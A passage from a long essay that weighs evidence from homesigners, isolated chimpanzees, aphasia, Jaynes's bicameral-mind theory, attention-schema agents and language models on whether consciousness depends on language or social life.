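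These results suggest that watching people for a lifetime is not enough to teach someone about false beliefs. But only four homesigners were tested, and half or more of the Spanish speakers failed too. If homesigners were as likely to pass as the Spanish speakers, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four would fail the cookie test and about a 15% chance that all four would fail the matchbox test. Gagne and Coppola point out that homesigners might do better on a test that measures where they look, without requiring them to choose an answer.

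Other studies make it hard to say exactly what language contributes. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research in which deaf children's vocabulary and grammar predicted how well they did even when the task needed few words. So language seems to help with the reasoning as well as with following the question. But Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, found that children with cochlear implants did better than chance when they heard a story in words but not when they saw one without words.

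People may also have some self-knowledge without being able to read other people's minds. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) report that adult homesigners succeed on "representational change" tasks, which typically ask people what they themselves believed before they learned the truth. If homesigners remember having been wrong, and not just what they did, they know something about their own minds that they can't yet apply to other people's. That would be a problem for Carruthers's view that people learn their own beliefs by turning mindreading on themselves.

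Nothing in these studies suggests that the homesigners lacked conscious experience. They picked stickers they liked and realised that a stranger might like different ones. A theory that people have no experiences until they understand false beliefs would imply that these four sociable adults had no conscious experiences.

### Chimpanzees reared alone

Scientists once raised chimpanzees without company. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees recognised themselves in a mirror. At first they behaved as if the reflection were a stranger, but after a few days they used it to inspect their teeth and groom places they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted red marks on an eyebrow and an ear. When they woke and saw a mirror, they touched the marks.

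The following year, Gallup and his colleagues compared three wild-born chimpanzees with three that had grown up in isolation. Only the wild-born animals recognised themselves. In a related experiment, two of the isolated chimpanzees spent three months living with companions and began to show signs of recognising themselves, while the third stayed alone and did not. Gallup linked this to the sociologist George Herbert Mead's theory that individuals get a sense of self by seeing themselves as others see them.

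The result is striking, but the sample is tiny. In 1993 Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues tested 105 chimpanzees and found that many, especially young ones, showed no sign of recognising themselves even though they had ordinary companions. If half of normally reared chimpanzees fail, all three in a random group will fail one time in eight.

Isolation also does much other damage. Chimpanzees reared alone rock back and forth, fear new things and explore less. Richard Davenport and his colleagues reported in 1973 that such chimpanzees still did worse at learning tasks many years later. An isolated chimpanzee might fail to recognise itself in a mirror because it is too frightened or too slow to learn how the reflection follows its movements. It may also never have seen a chimpanzee's face, and so have little reason to connect the face in the mirror with the body it can feel. Company would help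 with all these problems, so we can't tell from the recovery which one was responsible. Researchers could have learned more by giving some isolated animals puzzles, toys and films of other chimpanzees, but no companions.

The isolated chimpanzees probably still had experiences, whatever else they lacked. Human infants don't usually pass the mirror test until they are about two, according to *The Molecular Organization of Self-awareness*, yet almost everyone thinks a one-year-old feels something when she bumps her head. The chimpanzees' rocking and fear look much more like signs of suffering than of an absence of feeling.

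A girl known as Genie came about as close as any human being has to growing up without society. The authorities in California found her in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her shut in a room since she was a toddler, tied up for much of the time, and had punished her for making noise. She never mastered grammar, but after she had learned some words, she told the linguist Susan Curtiss and others, in short phrases, that her father had hit her with a piece of wood and made her cry. So she apparently remembered being hurt at a time when she had almost no language and almost no company. However, her carers already knew about the abuse and may have influenced how she described it. She also had not been completely alone, since she could have learned from her father despite his cruelty.

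### Adults who lose their words

Strokes can take language away from people who have used it all their lives. Patients with global aphasia, the most severe form of this loss, can barely speak, understand speech, read or write. Other patients keep many single words but lose grammar.

In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who could no longer make or understand sentences. Once they had explained the questions with single words and gestures, he could work out the causes of events and pass false-belief tasks. Five years later, Varley and her colleagues studied three men who couldn't tell "The lion killed the man" from "The man killed the lion". The men could still subtract numbers in the right order and do sums with brackets, where order matters just as it does in a sentence.

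Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used evidence from such patients in 2024 to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and not for thought. They also cited brain scans showing that the areas that respond to sentences are largely inactive when healthy people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about other people's minds.

A defender of the developmental claim can reasonably reply that these patients had decades of language before their strokes, and that what they learned from it may have outlasted it. The man who passed false-belief tasks without grammar may have needed grammar as a child to learn about false beliefs, which would fit the evidence from Nicaragua. Followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky can reply instead that language evolved for thinking, and that an inner form of it might survive when a stroke cuts off speech and comprehension. This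 is hard to test, because a patient who fails every language test would look the same with or without this inner language.

Losing language does make some kinds of thinking harder. In 2005 Juliana Baldo and her colleagues found that stroke patients with worse aphasia tended to do worse at working out a changing rule for sorting cards. Healthy people also did worse when they had to keep repeating a meaningless sound. But the strokes may have damaged other abilities along with language, and repeating a sound is distracting.

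People with aphasia still have experiences. They get frustrated, laugh at jokes and wince at injections. A doctor who counted only verbal reports would wrongly conclude that they were unconscious.

The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor lost language in 1996, when a blood vessel burst in the left side of her brain. She didn't know her own name, and her inner voice stopped. She told Radiolab that she felt joy, lived wholly in the present and couldn't tell where her body ended and the rest of the world began. When someone asked her who the president was, she spent hours picturing a president and then a map of the United States, but never connected the two.

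Taylor and Keller both connected language with a sense of self, but Taylor remembered her wordless time as unusually vivid, while Keller remembered hers as empty. Taylor's account has the same weakness as Keller's, since she gave it after eight years of recovery. The bleeding also took away her memories and affected her sense of her body, so the loss of words alone may not explain why she lost her sense of self.

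### The voice in the head

The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic account of how language might change the mind. In *Thought and Language* (1934), he argued that children first use speech with other people, then talk aloud to themselves, and finally talk to themselves silently. He thought children first exercise mental abilities with other people and later on their own. For example, a girl whose father asks "Where did you last have it?" when she loses something learns to ask herself the same question.

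Vygotsky studied how children talk to themselves by watching them play. When he made a task harder, for example by leaving out a pencil they needed, they talked to themselves about twice as much, which suggests that talking helped them think. When he put them among deaf children or foreigners who couldn't understand them, they talked to themselves much less. They seemed not to have fully separated talking to themselves from talking to others.

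A later experiment seemed to show what this inner language can do. Someone hides an object in one corner of a white, rectangular room and spins you round until you are lost. Diagonally opposite corners look the same, so you will choose correctly half the time. If one wall is blue, you can work out which corner is right. But Radiolab reports that even with the blue wall, rats choose correctly only half the time, and so do children until they are about six. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke found that adults did no better when they had to repeat a recorded voice word for word, which kept them from using language for anything else. She thinks that a phrase like "left of the blue wall" joins two pieces of information that the brain otherwise keeps apart.

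Later research weakened this conclusion. Valeria Sovrano and her colleagues showed in 2002 that fish can use a blue wall to find the right corner, and Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe reported in 2008 that adults could do it while repeating speech under slightly different conditions. Even if Spelke was right, the adults in her experiment presumably still experienced the wall as blue. They only lacked access to this information, in the sense that they couldn't use it to find the object.

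People also vary widely in how much they talk to themselves. In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave 30 students beepers that went off at random and asked them to note what was in their minds at each beep. Inner speech was present in about a quarter of the samples, and some students reported none. In 2024 Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. They were just as good at switching between tasks, although psychologists had expected inner speech to help with that.

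If consciousness consisted of inner speech, people who report little of it should be less conscious than everyone else. Nothing suggests that they are, and they could describe the pictures, feelings or wordless thoughts in their minds. But they may still have some inner speech, and some of them may talk to themselves more than they realise.

Benítez-Burraco and Ferretti (2025), in *Bridging consciousness to our narrative brain*, argue that human consciousness is largely a matter of telling stories to oneself. They define a story as a representation that links events in time and by cause, according to the goals of one or more characters. Making one requires abilities such as mindreading and imagining other times and places. They think these abilities improved as humans became less aggressive and more cooperative, and that people told each other stories that held groups together. They also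 think the stories people told themselves became richer as languages did.

They distinguish two kinds of consciousness. Proto-narrative consciousness is mostly a matter of experience, doesn't need language and exists to some degree in other animals. Narrative consciousness needs language, is mostly not a matter of experience and is found only in humans. Their theory is much less radical than it sounds, because on their theory a baby, a dog or a homesigner can feel pain, and language only gives people a richer sense of their own lives. But they also write that "a true consciousness emerges" when children master storytelling, which suggests that the earlier kind isn't true consciousness.

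Some of their evidence is weak. They mention that patients with disorders of consciousness respond less uniformly to a spoken story than healthy people do, as if a failure of narrative explained the loss of consciousness, but people who are barely conscious can't follow a story anyway. They also rely on a link between awareness and memory for events in one's own life. The best-known patient without such memories, a Canadian known as K.C., remained conscious even though he had lost much of the story of his life. He could not recall a single event from his past or imagine what he would do the next day, but he could still hold a conversation, play cards and enjoy a joke.

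### Hearing "pumpkin" and seeing one

Words can affect experience more directly. In 2013 Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward showed a picture of an object, such as a pumpkin, to one of a person's eyes while flashing bright, changing patterns to the other. The patterns can keep the picture out of awareness for several seconds. People were better at detecting that a picture was there if they had just heard the object's name than if they had heard only noise, and worse if they had heard the wrong name. They had to say only whether they saw anything, not what it was, so they could not succeed just by repeating the word.

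Markus Ostarek and Falk Huettig found a similar effect in 2017. In their experiment, a word helped people most when the picture appeared 200 to 400 milliseconds after the word began, and the benefit had faded by 600 milliseconds. This timing suggests that hearing "bottle" briefly prepares the visual system for something shaped like a bottle.

This is the best evidence that language can change what someone experiences, not just what she says or thinks about it. But expecting to see a bottle for any other reason might work just as well. To test whether words are special, researchers need to compare them with other cues, such as the clink of glass. The effect is also limited to pictures that are barely visible, and people can see objects in plain view without hearing their names.

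Researchers could test a bolder prediction of the developmental claim on homesigners. If people need language to become aware of what is in front of them, homesigners should need a much clearer picture than other people do before they see anything, even when nobody hears a word. If words only help people see what they are about to be shown, homesigners should see the pumpkin as easily as anyone else when nobody hears a word.

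## Evidence from ancient texts and other cultures

In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), the psychologist Julian Jaynes claimed that whole civilisations once had language and even writing but no consciousness. He thought people learned to be conscious only about three thousand years ago, and he looked for evidence of this in ancient texts.

### An inner space made of words

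Most disputes about Jaynes's theory depend on what he meant by consciousness. He defined it in his 1983 lecture *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*: "Subjective conscious mind is an analog of what we call the real world."

People build this analog out of metaphors. Someone who has solved a problem says that she "sees" the answer. Real seeing happens in a space, so the word suggests a space too. With repetition, she develops an inner space where she can approach a problem or push it to the back of her mind. Jaynes called this mind-space and considered it the main feature of consciousness. The second feature is the analog "I", which moves around mind-space as the body moves around a room. If you remember your last swim, you may well see yourself from above, though you never had that view while swimming. In Jaynes's terms, your analog "I" sees this. The third feature is narratization,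 or fitting events into a story with a before and an after.

Jaynes thought people could perceive, learn, speak and solve problems without consciousness. In 1901 Karl Marbe asked trained observers which of two weights was heavier, and they could find nothing in their minds that corresponded to the judgement itself. Jaynes also argued that anyone who thinks perception requires consciousness must accept that white blood cells are conscious, since they sense bacteria. That doesn't follow, because some sensing could be conscious and some not, as blindsight suggests.

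By this definition, consciousness is a form of self-consciousness, and someone without it could still feel pain from a burn. In *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices*, Harnad (2008) objects that being conscious means feeling, so the ancient Greeks were conscious and so are dogs. But Jaynes may sometimes have meant experience as well. In 2010, Block relayed an account from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had asked Jaynes what it was like to perceive things before people invented consciousness. According to Quine, Jaynes answered that it was like nothing at all, as it is for a table or a chair.

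### Voices in place of decisions

Jaynes called the earlier mind "bicameral", after a parliament with two chambers. One part made decisions and the other obeyed. People got through an ordinary day by habit. When habit failed, the stress set off a hallucinated voice. They took it for a god's and had no inner space in which to question it. Jaynes suggested that the right half of the brain produced the voice and the left half heard it, but he didn't consider this essential to the theory.

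Jaynes thought the voices people heard first helped them stick to a task. According to *The onset of data-driven mental archeology* (Ribeiro, 2014), he believed the voices began as memories of a chief's commands, which people went on hearing after the chief died. In his view, from about 9000 BC the voices let large numbers of people live together in towns, because everyone could hear the ruler's orders wherever they were.

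In Jaynes's theory, group living explains the voices more than it explains consciousness. He thought people became conscious between about 1400 and 600 BC, when overpopulation, mass migration and writing had weakened the voices. Writing had this effect because people could turn away from a written order, which they couldn't do with a voice in their head. Jaynes did think consciousness then had a social use, since it helped people deceive one another.

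Jaynes's main evidence is the *Iliad*. He found that nobody in the parts he considered oldest introspects, reminisces or sits down to make a decision. Instead, gods tell people what to do. Agamemnon says that Zeus and fate caused him to take Achilles' mistress. In the *Odyssey*, which he dated at least a century later, the hero schemes for himself. Over the following centuries, Greek words such as *psyche* and *phrenes* came to refer to the mind instead of physical things.

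Jaynes found a similar change in the Near East. Mesopotamian texts describe people asking statues of gods for directions and getting them. Later, a Babylonian poet complains, "My god has forsaken me and disappeared", and Assyrian kings write anxiously to astrologers, who forbid them to leave the house. In the Hebrew Bible, Jaynes contrasted Amos (about 800 BC), who relays the words of God, with Ecclesiastes (about 200 BC), who reflects on life and time. He also cited a survey in which about half the respondents had heard voices at some point.

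The survey makes it more believable that many ancient people heard voices, but it also weakens the theory. Jaynes corresponded with people who had heard voices for a time and otherwise led normal lives. They could reflect on the experience, so hearing voices doesn't stop someone from having an inner space. A poem full of gods giving orders is therefore poor evidence that its characters or its audience lacked an inner space.

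### A computer looks for introspection

Diuk, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2012), in *A quantitative philology of introspection*, tried to measure the change Jaynes described. Homer has no word for introspection, so they looked for words related to it.

1. They gave a program almost 38,000 short texts of the kind American students read. The program gave words that tend to occur in the same texts similar positions in a space with 300 dimensions.
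2. For each word in an ancient work, they calculated how close it was to "introspection", on a scale from −1 to 1, and marked every word that scored above 0.15.
3. They then worked out the share of marked words in each stretch of 500 words. A stretch with 20 marked words, for example, would score 0.04.

The New Testament scored higher than the Old, and Augustine's *Confessions*, from about AD 398, scored higher still. Scores for Greek literature rose steeply from Homer to about 400–300 BC, much as Jaynes would expect, but then fell abruptly before rising again in Roman texts. In twentieth-century books, the score dropped around both world wars and climbed after 1945. Diuk and colleagues ran the same analysis on 200 basic words, such as those found across Indo-European languages, and did not find the same pattern.

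The score's later rises and falls make it hard to treat as a measure of consciousness. Nobody thinks the Greeks became less conscious after Plato, or that readers did in 1914. The score reflects what people write about, which Diuk and colleagues think depends heavily on the state of society. It also depends on genre, since an autobiography usually contains more about the mind than a war poem does. And because the program was trained on English texts, it was run on translations of the ancient works, so the score partly reflects the translators' vocabulary.

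In 2021 Boban Dedović counted words about the mind in 34 versions of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, and his results supported some of Jaynes's claims. Genre is less of a problem in this comparison because both poems are epics. But their subjects differ, and a poet has more reason to mention minds in a story about a man who tricks his way home than in one about a siege.

### Schemers, Incas and Australians

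In a 1977 newspaper review, *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?*, Block listed ancient stories that don't fit the theory. In the *Iliad*, Patroclus disguises himself as Achilles to scare the Trojans, and a Trojan spy gives up secrets in return for a promise of safety, but his captors kill him anyway. In Genesis, Joseph's brothers dip his coat in goat's blood to deceive their father. Block added that even if a voice told Odysseus to build the wooden horse, Odysseus still thought of the plan, because the voice was his own.

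Jaynes could reply that Odysseus's brain worked out the plan unconsciously and then announced it. He believed people solve most problems this way even now. But Odysseus's lies are harder for him to explain, because he thought the usefulness of deceit was one reason consciousness spread.

Jaynes admitted that some speeches in the *Iliad* don't fit, including a famous one by Achilles, and pointed out that people kept adding to the poem for centuries. That is reasonable if scholars have other grounds for dating a speech late, but if they date it late because it is introspective, nothing in the poem could count against the theory. Jaynes himself rejected a weaker version of his theory, in which consciousness began soon after language and existed alongside the voices, because it was almost impossible to disprove.

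Peoples who had little contact with the Near East are a bigger problem for Jaynes's theory. According to Block, Jaynes held that the Incas were not conscious until the Spanish conquered them in the sixteenth century, and his main evidence was how easy the conquest was. Smallpox and a civil war better explain why the Incas fell so easily.

People had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, and most of their descendants had no contact with Near Eastern civilisation until the eighteenth century. They had no cities ruled by gods, so they never went through the collapse that supposedly made people conscious. Yet they planned, remembered and told stories about themselves. If they invented consciousness independently, as Jaynes could argue, then it doesn't need the upheavals he thought produced it. Consciousness may not need the metaphor of seeing either. In 2000 the linguists Nicholas Evans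 and David Wilkins reported that Australian languages usually take their words for thinking and knowing from hearing.

### Gravity or baseball

Block mainly objected that Jaynes confused how people think with their theories about how they think. The ancients may have made decisions much as we do but wrongly believed that gods made those decisions. In a second review, from 1981, Block argued that Jaynes had shown at most that the *concept* of consciousness arrived late. People could have been conscious long before that, just as there was gravity before Newton had a concept of it. Block granted that people who thought gods controlled them may have been less introspective, much as Freud's ideas seem to have made later generations more introspective.

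The history of the word "consciousness" supports Block. Hacker points out in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness* that the ancients had no term for it, although they did ask how we know our own perceptions and thoughts. Jaynes considered the Greeks conscious by about 600 BC, so even in his account, people can be conscious for centuries without a word for it.

In *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology* (1986), Dennett replied that some things cannot exist before their concepts. Baseball and money, for example, did not exist before people had the concepts of them. A lion that kills an antelope does nothing wrong, because right and wrong exist only among creatures that have those ideas. Dennett thought consciousness might be similar. He was happy to drop Jaynes's claims about hallucinations and the two halves of the brain, but he wanted to keep the idea that new concepts reorganised the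 mind, as new software changes what a computer can do.

But baseball and software support different claims. People running around a field are playing baseball only if they are following its rules, so the concept is part of the game, which makes baseball a model for the constitutive claim. Software changes how a computer works, and the computer needs no concept of software. This is a model for the developmental claim, and it fits Jaynes's inner storytelling better. A woman going over yesterday's quarrel may be using abilities she got from language, but she doesn't need the concept of consciousness to do it.

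Sleutels (2006), in *Greek Zombies*, thinks that by consciousness Jaynes meant something like Block's access consciousness. But if the ancients had a theory that gods ran their minds, they must have had concepts they could reason with, which would make them conscious in this sense. If they were not conscious, they seemingly had no concepts. Sleutels avoids this dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of concept. Our concept of a cow lets us infer that a cow is an animal and gives milk. A bicameral person's concept would only make him respond the same way to every cow, and he couldn't use it to draw or question any inference.

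That is hard to believe of the people who wrote the texts. Babylonian scribes solved quadratic equations, and Hammurabi's laws, from about 1750 BC, varied the penalty for a builder whose house collapsed according to whom it killed. Sleutels claims only that such minds were possible, not that Jaynes's history is right. He also accepts that a concept's absence from surviving texts is weak evidence, since the relevant texts may be lost. He thinks texts that describe a rival idea of the mind, such as a mind made up of gods' voices, would be stronger evidence.

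Block's critics and defenders often discuss the experience animals have as they deal with their surroundings together with the silent inner talk of human adults. The philosopher Gary Williams separated the two in his 2011 defense of Jaynes. He reserves the word "consciousness" for the inner talk, which he says children learn through language and storytelling. This version is believable, but it concedes Block's most important point, because it allows that a Bronze Age Greek felt pain when he was burned.

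### Whether a robot sees red

Many philosophers think their idea of phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, tested this with stories about a human or a simple robot looking for a red box. In one version, the robot found the box and put it by the door. In another, the box gave it an electric shock, and it didn't try to move the box again. Participants rated whether it had seen red or felt pain.

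Philosophers tended to say that the robot neither saw red nor felt pain. Non-philosophers tended to say that it saw red but felt no pain. If non-philosophers had thought of both as examples of phenomenal consciousness, they should have given the same answer to both questions. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, found the same pattern in a cross-cultural study, even when they asked whether the robot was "experiencing" red.

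Sytsma and Machery first suggested that ordinary people connect experience with valence, since pain is unpleasant and red is not. But Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan found that answers about smells and emotions depended more on what the robot was for. Sytsma later proposed that people think colours belong to objects and pains belong to bodies. In *Where Is Your Pain?*, Kim, Poth and colleagues found that both Americans and South Koreans tended to treat pain as a state of the body, so the tendency is probably not a quirk of English.

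*Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) addresses the worry that "seeing red" may mean only telling red from other colours. In its follow-up studies, people were willing to say both that a robot detected a colour and that it saw one. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because they may have meant much the same by both words.

Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, considers the question still open because two examples are not enough. A fair test would also include sounds, smells, emotions and thoughts, and mental states that involve no experience. There is also some evidence on the other side. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* describes a 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, in which people were more doubtful that science could fully explain something if it involved subjective experience. They seem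 to share at least some of the philosophers' puzzlement.

If the philosophers' idea turns out to be rare, that would support the concept claim, because it would suggest that people get the idea from a particular kind of education. But experience could still be far older than the idea, just as gravity is older than Newton's concept of it.

It would also be a reason not to read too much into the *Iliad*, because most people today would lack the idea too. The ancient Greeks may still have had to learn to tell themselves stories about their own lives, as Jaynes thought. But we can't learn from the poem how a Greek child's mind developed, or whether its first listeners went over their own memories. Jaynes suggested studying children who are learning to be conscious now. If he was right, they should be unable to picture themselves in the past or the future until they have learned to talk about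 the mind as if it were a place.

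## Evidence from simulated agents and language models

Researchers can add or remove a single mechanism in an artificial agent and see what changes, whereas they can't raise an ancient Greek child again with different metaphors. They have used such agents to study Graziano's idea that the brain models its own attention and Tomasello's idea that humans have a special motive to share goals. Language models were not built as experiments of this kind, but they use language fluently without having had a childhood, a body or companions.

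### Agents that model their own attention

In many AI systems, "attention" is a calculation that gives some parts of the input more influence than others. It selects information, as attention in a brain does, but it works very differently. An artificial attention schema is an extra component that learns to predict what the system will select.

In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano reported that a simple agent controlled its attention much better with a model of that attention than without one. The agent worked alone, so the result fits Graziano's later view that animals modeled their own attention before they modeled the attention of others.

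Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, looked for a social benefit of modelling attention. They compared five agent designs, one of which had attention but no model of it. Three others added a second network that worked before attention, after it or alongside it. The fifth, closest to Graziano's theory, had a second network that learned to predict the agent's attention and could switch parts of it off.

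The agents played two cooperative games. In GhostRun, a team lost points for every ghost its members could see. In MazeCleaners, two agents shared points for cleaning a 13-by-13 maze. The fifth design did best in both, but Liu and colleagues call its advantage marginal and their results preliminary. They also didn't test whether the second network represented other agents' attention. Better teamwork may not explain the result, because an agent that only controlled its own attention better might also see fewer ghosts.

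An attention schema could help a team by making an agent better at reading others, or by making it easier for others to read. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested both possibilities. They trained networks to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks, and gave some of them a schema. They recorded the attention of some networks, the senders, and scrambled a copy of each recording. Other networks, the receivers, had to learn to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

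| Sender | Receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Schema | 80.9% |
| Schema | No schema | 70.6% |
| No schema | Schema | 54.6% |
| No schema | No schema | 52.8% |

The sender's schema raised the score by 18 to 26 percentage points, while the receiver's raised it by only 2 to 10. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict itself becomes more regular, which makes it easier for others to predict. The schema did not significantly improve the sorting of pictures, so the benefit probably didn't come just from a more complicated network.

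The result may have a simpler explanation. The schema could switch off parts of the sender's attention, and the receivers got recordings with those parts blanked out. A pattern of blanks may be easy to distinguish from a scrambled one, whether or not the sender has learned to predict itself. To rule this out, researchers would need to test senders that can switch attention off but don't learn to predict it.

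In another experiment, two networks coloured a picture together. On each turn, each chose some pixels without knowing the other's choice. If they coloured *n* new pixels and both chose *m* of the same ones, their shared reward was

R = 0.5*n* / (1 + 1.7*m*).

Colouring 100 new pixels would earn 50 points if the networks did not overlap, but only about 18.5 if they overlapped on a single pixel. Pairs averaged 2.04 points when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while its partner continued to limit how many it coloured. Apparently, only the network without a schema had learned to predict its partner.

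This suggests that the main social benefit of modelling your own attention may be that others can understand you. Farrell and colleagues accept that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition. Predators can more easily catch a gazelle if they can predict its movements, so selection would favour being predictable only in animals that gained more from cooperating than they lost to rivals and predators.

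### Rewards for getting a response

The shared reward in the colouring task encouraged the networks to coordinate from the start. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) asked what would make agents seek each other out when no task requires it.

Researchers simulated an experiment that psychologists have done with people. Two people each use a mouse to move a marker around a circle. A person feels a buzz when her marker meets the other person's marker, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other person at a set distance. When the two markers meet, both people feel a buzz, but when one person meets the other's shadow, only the first person does. People end up spending most of their time with each other.

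Fernando and colleagues gave their agents no points for meeting. Instead, they tried several internal rewards.

| What earned an agent points | Did the agents prefer each other? |
|---|---|
| Curiosity: being surprised after a confident prediction | No |
| Imitation: copying the other's pattern of contacts, or having its own copied | Yes |
| Mutual influence: a close statistical link between what one agent did and what the other did next, in both directions | Yes |
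| Mutual influence, with a delay that forced agents to anticipate each other | Yes |

Curious agents could always find something surprising about a fixed object, because their predictions were never perfect. The other rewards succeeded partly by design, because a fixed object can't copy anyone or respond. But curiosity's failure is informative, since other researchers had proposed that people seek one another out because people are surprising.

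In a further task, one agent received a private signal that told it which half of the circle the other agent should be in. The first agent earned points while the second was there, but the second earned nothing for going. The second agent cooperated only when there was also a reward for mutual influence. The first agent could then make the trip worthwhile just by interacting, and it led its partner to the correct half. When Fernando and colleagues rewarded agents only for influencing, and not for being influenced, agents with no task still sought each other out. In the task with the private signal, however, they spent less time together, and the first agent had more trouble guiding the second. Being easy to influence seems to help when one partner has information the other lacks.

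Fernando and colleagues think humans evolved a motive like this during the Paleolithic, as people who learned to coordinate came to find coordinating rewarding in itself. The simulations don't test that history, because the programmers supplied the rewards. Each agent also learned with only one partner and would probably do badly with a new one.

All these experiments test whether a mechanism is useful, not whether a system that has it feels anything. A supporter of attention schema theory might reply that awareness is just a model of attention. But Liu and colleagues say their agents' model of attention is far from the rich and coherent one the theory describes, so even a supporter needn't think the agents were aware of the ghosts.

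### Language without company

Babies have company before they have language, and homesigners have it without a shared language. Language models are nearly the opposite, with language but little company. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. These models should be conscious if language is enough to produce consciousness, but not if consciousness also requires growing up among others.

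But this comparison is useful only if we can tell independently whether a model is conscious. We can't rely on what the model says about itself, because it has learned from countless descriptions of what people feel. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that one of the company's models showed signs of sentience. According to *Behaviourism's Revenge*, a growing number of users have since said that their AI assistants or companions are conscious or have real feelings. A model that describes loneliness movingly might be lonely, but it could write the same words if it had learned only how lonely people write. If people chose partners as they do in Bidner and Francois's model, machines that could describe guilt this easily would presumably destroy guilt's value as a signal.

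In *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, Babic and Wilson (2026) argue that philosophers' accounts of how one person can know that another has a mind are unlikely to establish whether an AI system is conscious, even if they work for humans and some animals. For example, a woman can infer that her husband is in pain partly because he has a body like hers, whereas the most obvious thing a language model shares with her is the words it uses.

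The view that human consciousness is largely storytelling has no clear implication for language models. These models can tell stories, including first-person ones, in which events follow from the characters' goals. If this ability makes consciousness human, it could give them something like human consciousness. But Benítez-Burraco and Ferretti think human storytelling builds on an older, wordless kind of consciousness that other animals share. A model without this older kind could tell the story of a life without having any experiences.

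### Machines with a language of their own

Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi (2021), in *Conscious AI*, draw on Mead's idea that people become aware of themselves through others. They propose that machines would become conscious when two of them created their own language for their internal states, without human influence. On this view, even perfect English is not evidence that a language model is conscious, because the model learned it from humans.

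This is too strict as a general account of consciousness, because nearly all children learn a language that already exists. The deaf pupils in Nicaragua who created one are a rare exception. It makes more sense as a test for machines, since a machine can't have copied a language that it helped to invent. But the test may be too easy to pass. Two delivery robots could develop a signal for a low battery, which is an internal state, without feeling tired. Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi say they are not trying to solve the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with experience.

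It is also unclear what would count as social interaction for a machine. In *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues (2017) proposed comparing animals and machines by their social complexity, independence and ability to process information. They likened the Go program AlphaGo's training against itself to learning through social interaction. If playing against itself counts as social, a machine hardly needs other agents to meet a social requirement for consciousness.

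Fernando and colleagues imagine newborn babies raised on a desert island by soulless robots, and ask whether the babies would develop a language. They think a system like ChatGPT would not reinvent language if its training data contained none. They write that, in this sense, it may understand language but does not want to be understood enough to invent one.

In a second paper, *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), they argue that the human wish to be understood led people to create mime, language and art, and that access consciousness depends on such public forms of expression. They think this also explains why experience seems so mysterious. The optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, while a reader takes in text at about 190 bits per second, so no description can capture everything a person sees. They suggest giving language models a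 similar social drive, but say that their theory doesn't explain why there is experience at all.

Fernando and colleagues' claim about access consciousness seems too strong. They accept that some animals decline a memory test when they are likely to fail. Such an animal uses information to control its behavior without words or pictures, and this control is a large part of what Block means by access.

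Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a different test in 2017. They would keep a machine from learning anything about consciousness and then see whether it could grasp ideas such as a mind leaving its body. This would prevent the machine from copying what people say about consciousness, but a pass would still be ambiguous. If Graziano is right, any machine with a suitable model of its attention, and the words to describe it, would say it had non-physical awareness.

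### Sharing a world with a machine

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to look for a hidden fact about what a chatbot feels. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in arguing that words like "pain" and "aware" get their meaning from the life people share. For example, if you touch something hot, I see you flinch and I sympathise.

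People extend these words to other creatures by getting to know them. Divers have spent years watching octopuses, and a 2021 review found that octopuses met seven of eight criteria for sentience. British law recognised them as sentient the following year, although no one had direct access to an octopus's experience.

Shanahan thinks that something is a candidate for consciousness only if people could, at least in principle, meet it in a shared world and see purposes in its behaviour. He imagines that astronauts find an inert white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that it runs a simulated world with an agent inside, and they work out how to enter that world. They still don't know whether the agent is conscious, but they can spend time with it.

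On Shanahan's view, a chatbot that only exchanges text isn't a candidate for consciousness because it has no body in any world. Giving it pictures or a web browser doesn't change that. But a robot or a character in a virtual world could be a candidate, and engineers have already used language models to control robots, so his argument doesn't exclude everything built from a language model.

Chatbots are harder to exclude than he suggests. He counts a brain in a vat as a candidate because someone could reconnect it to its body, but someone could also connect a chatbot's model to a robot. He could reply that the brain once had a body and the model never did, but that would also exclude a brain grown in the vat.

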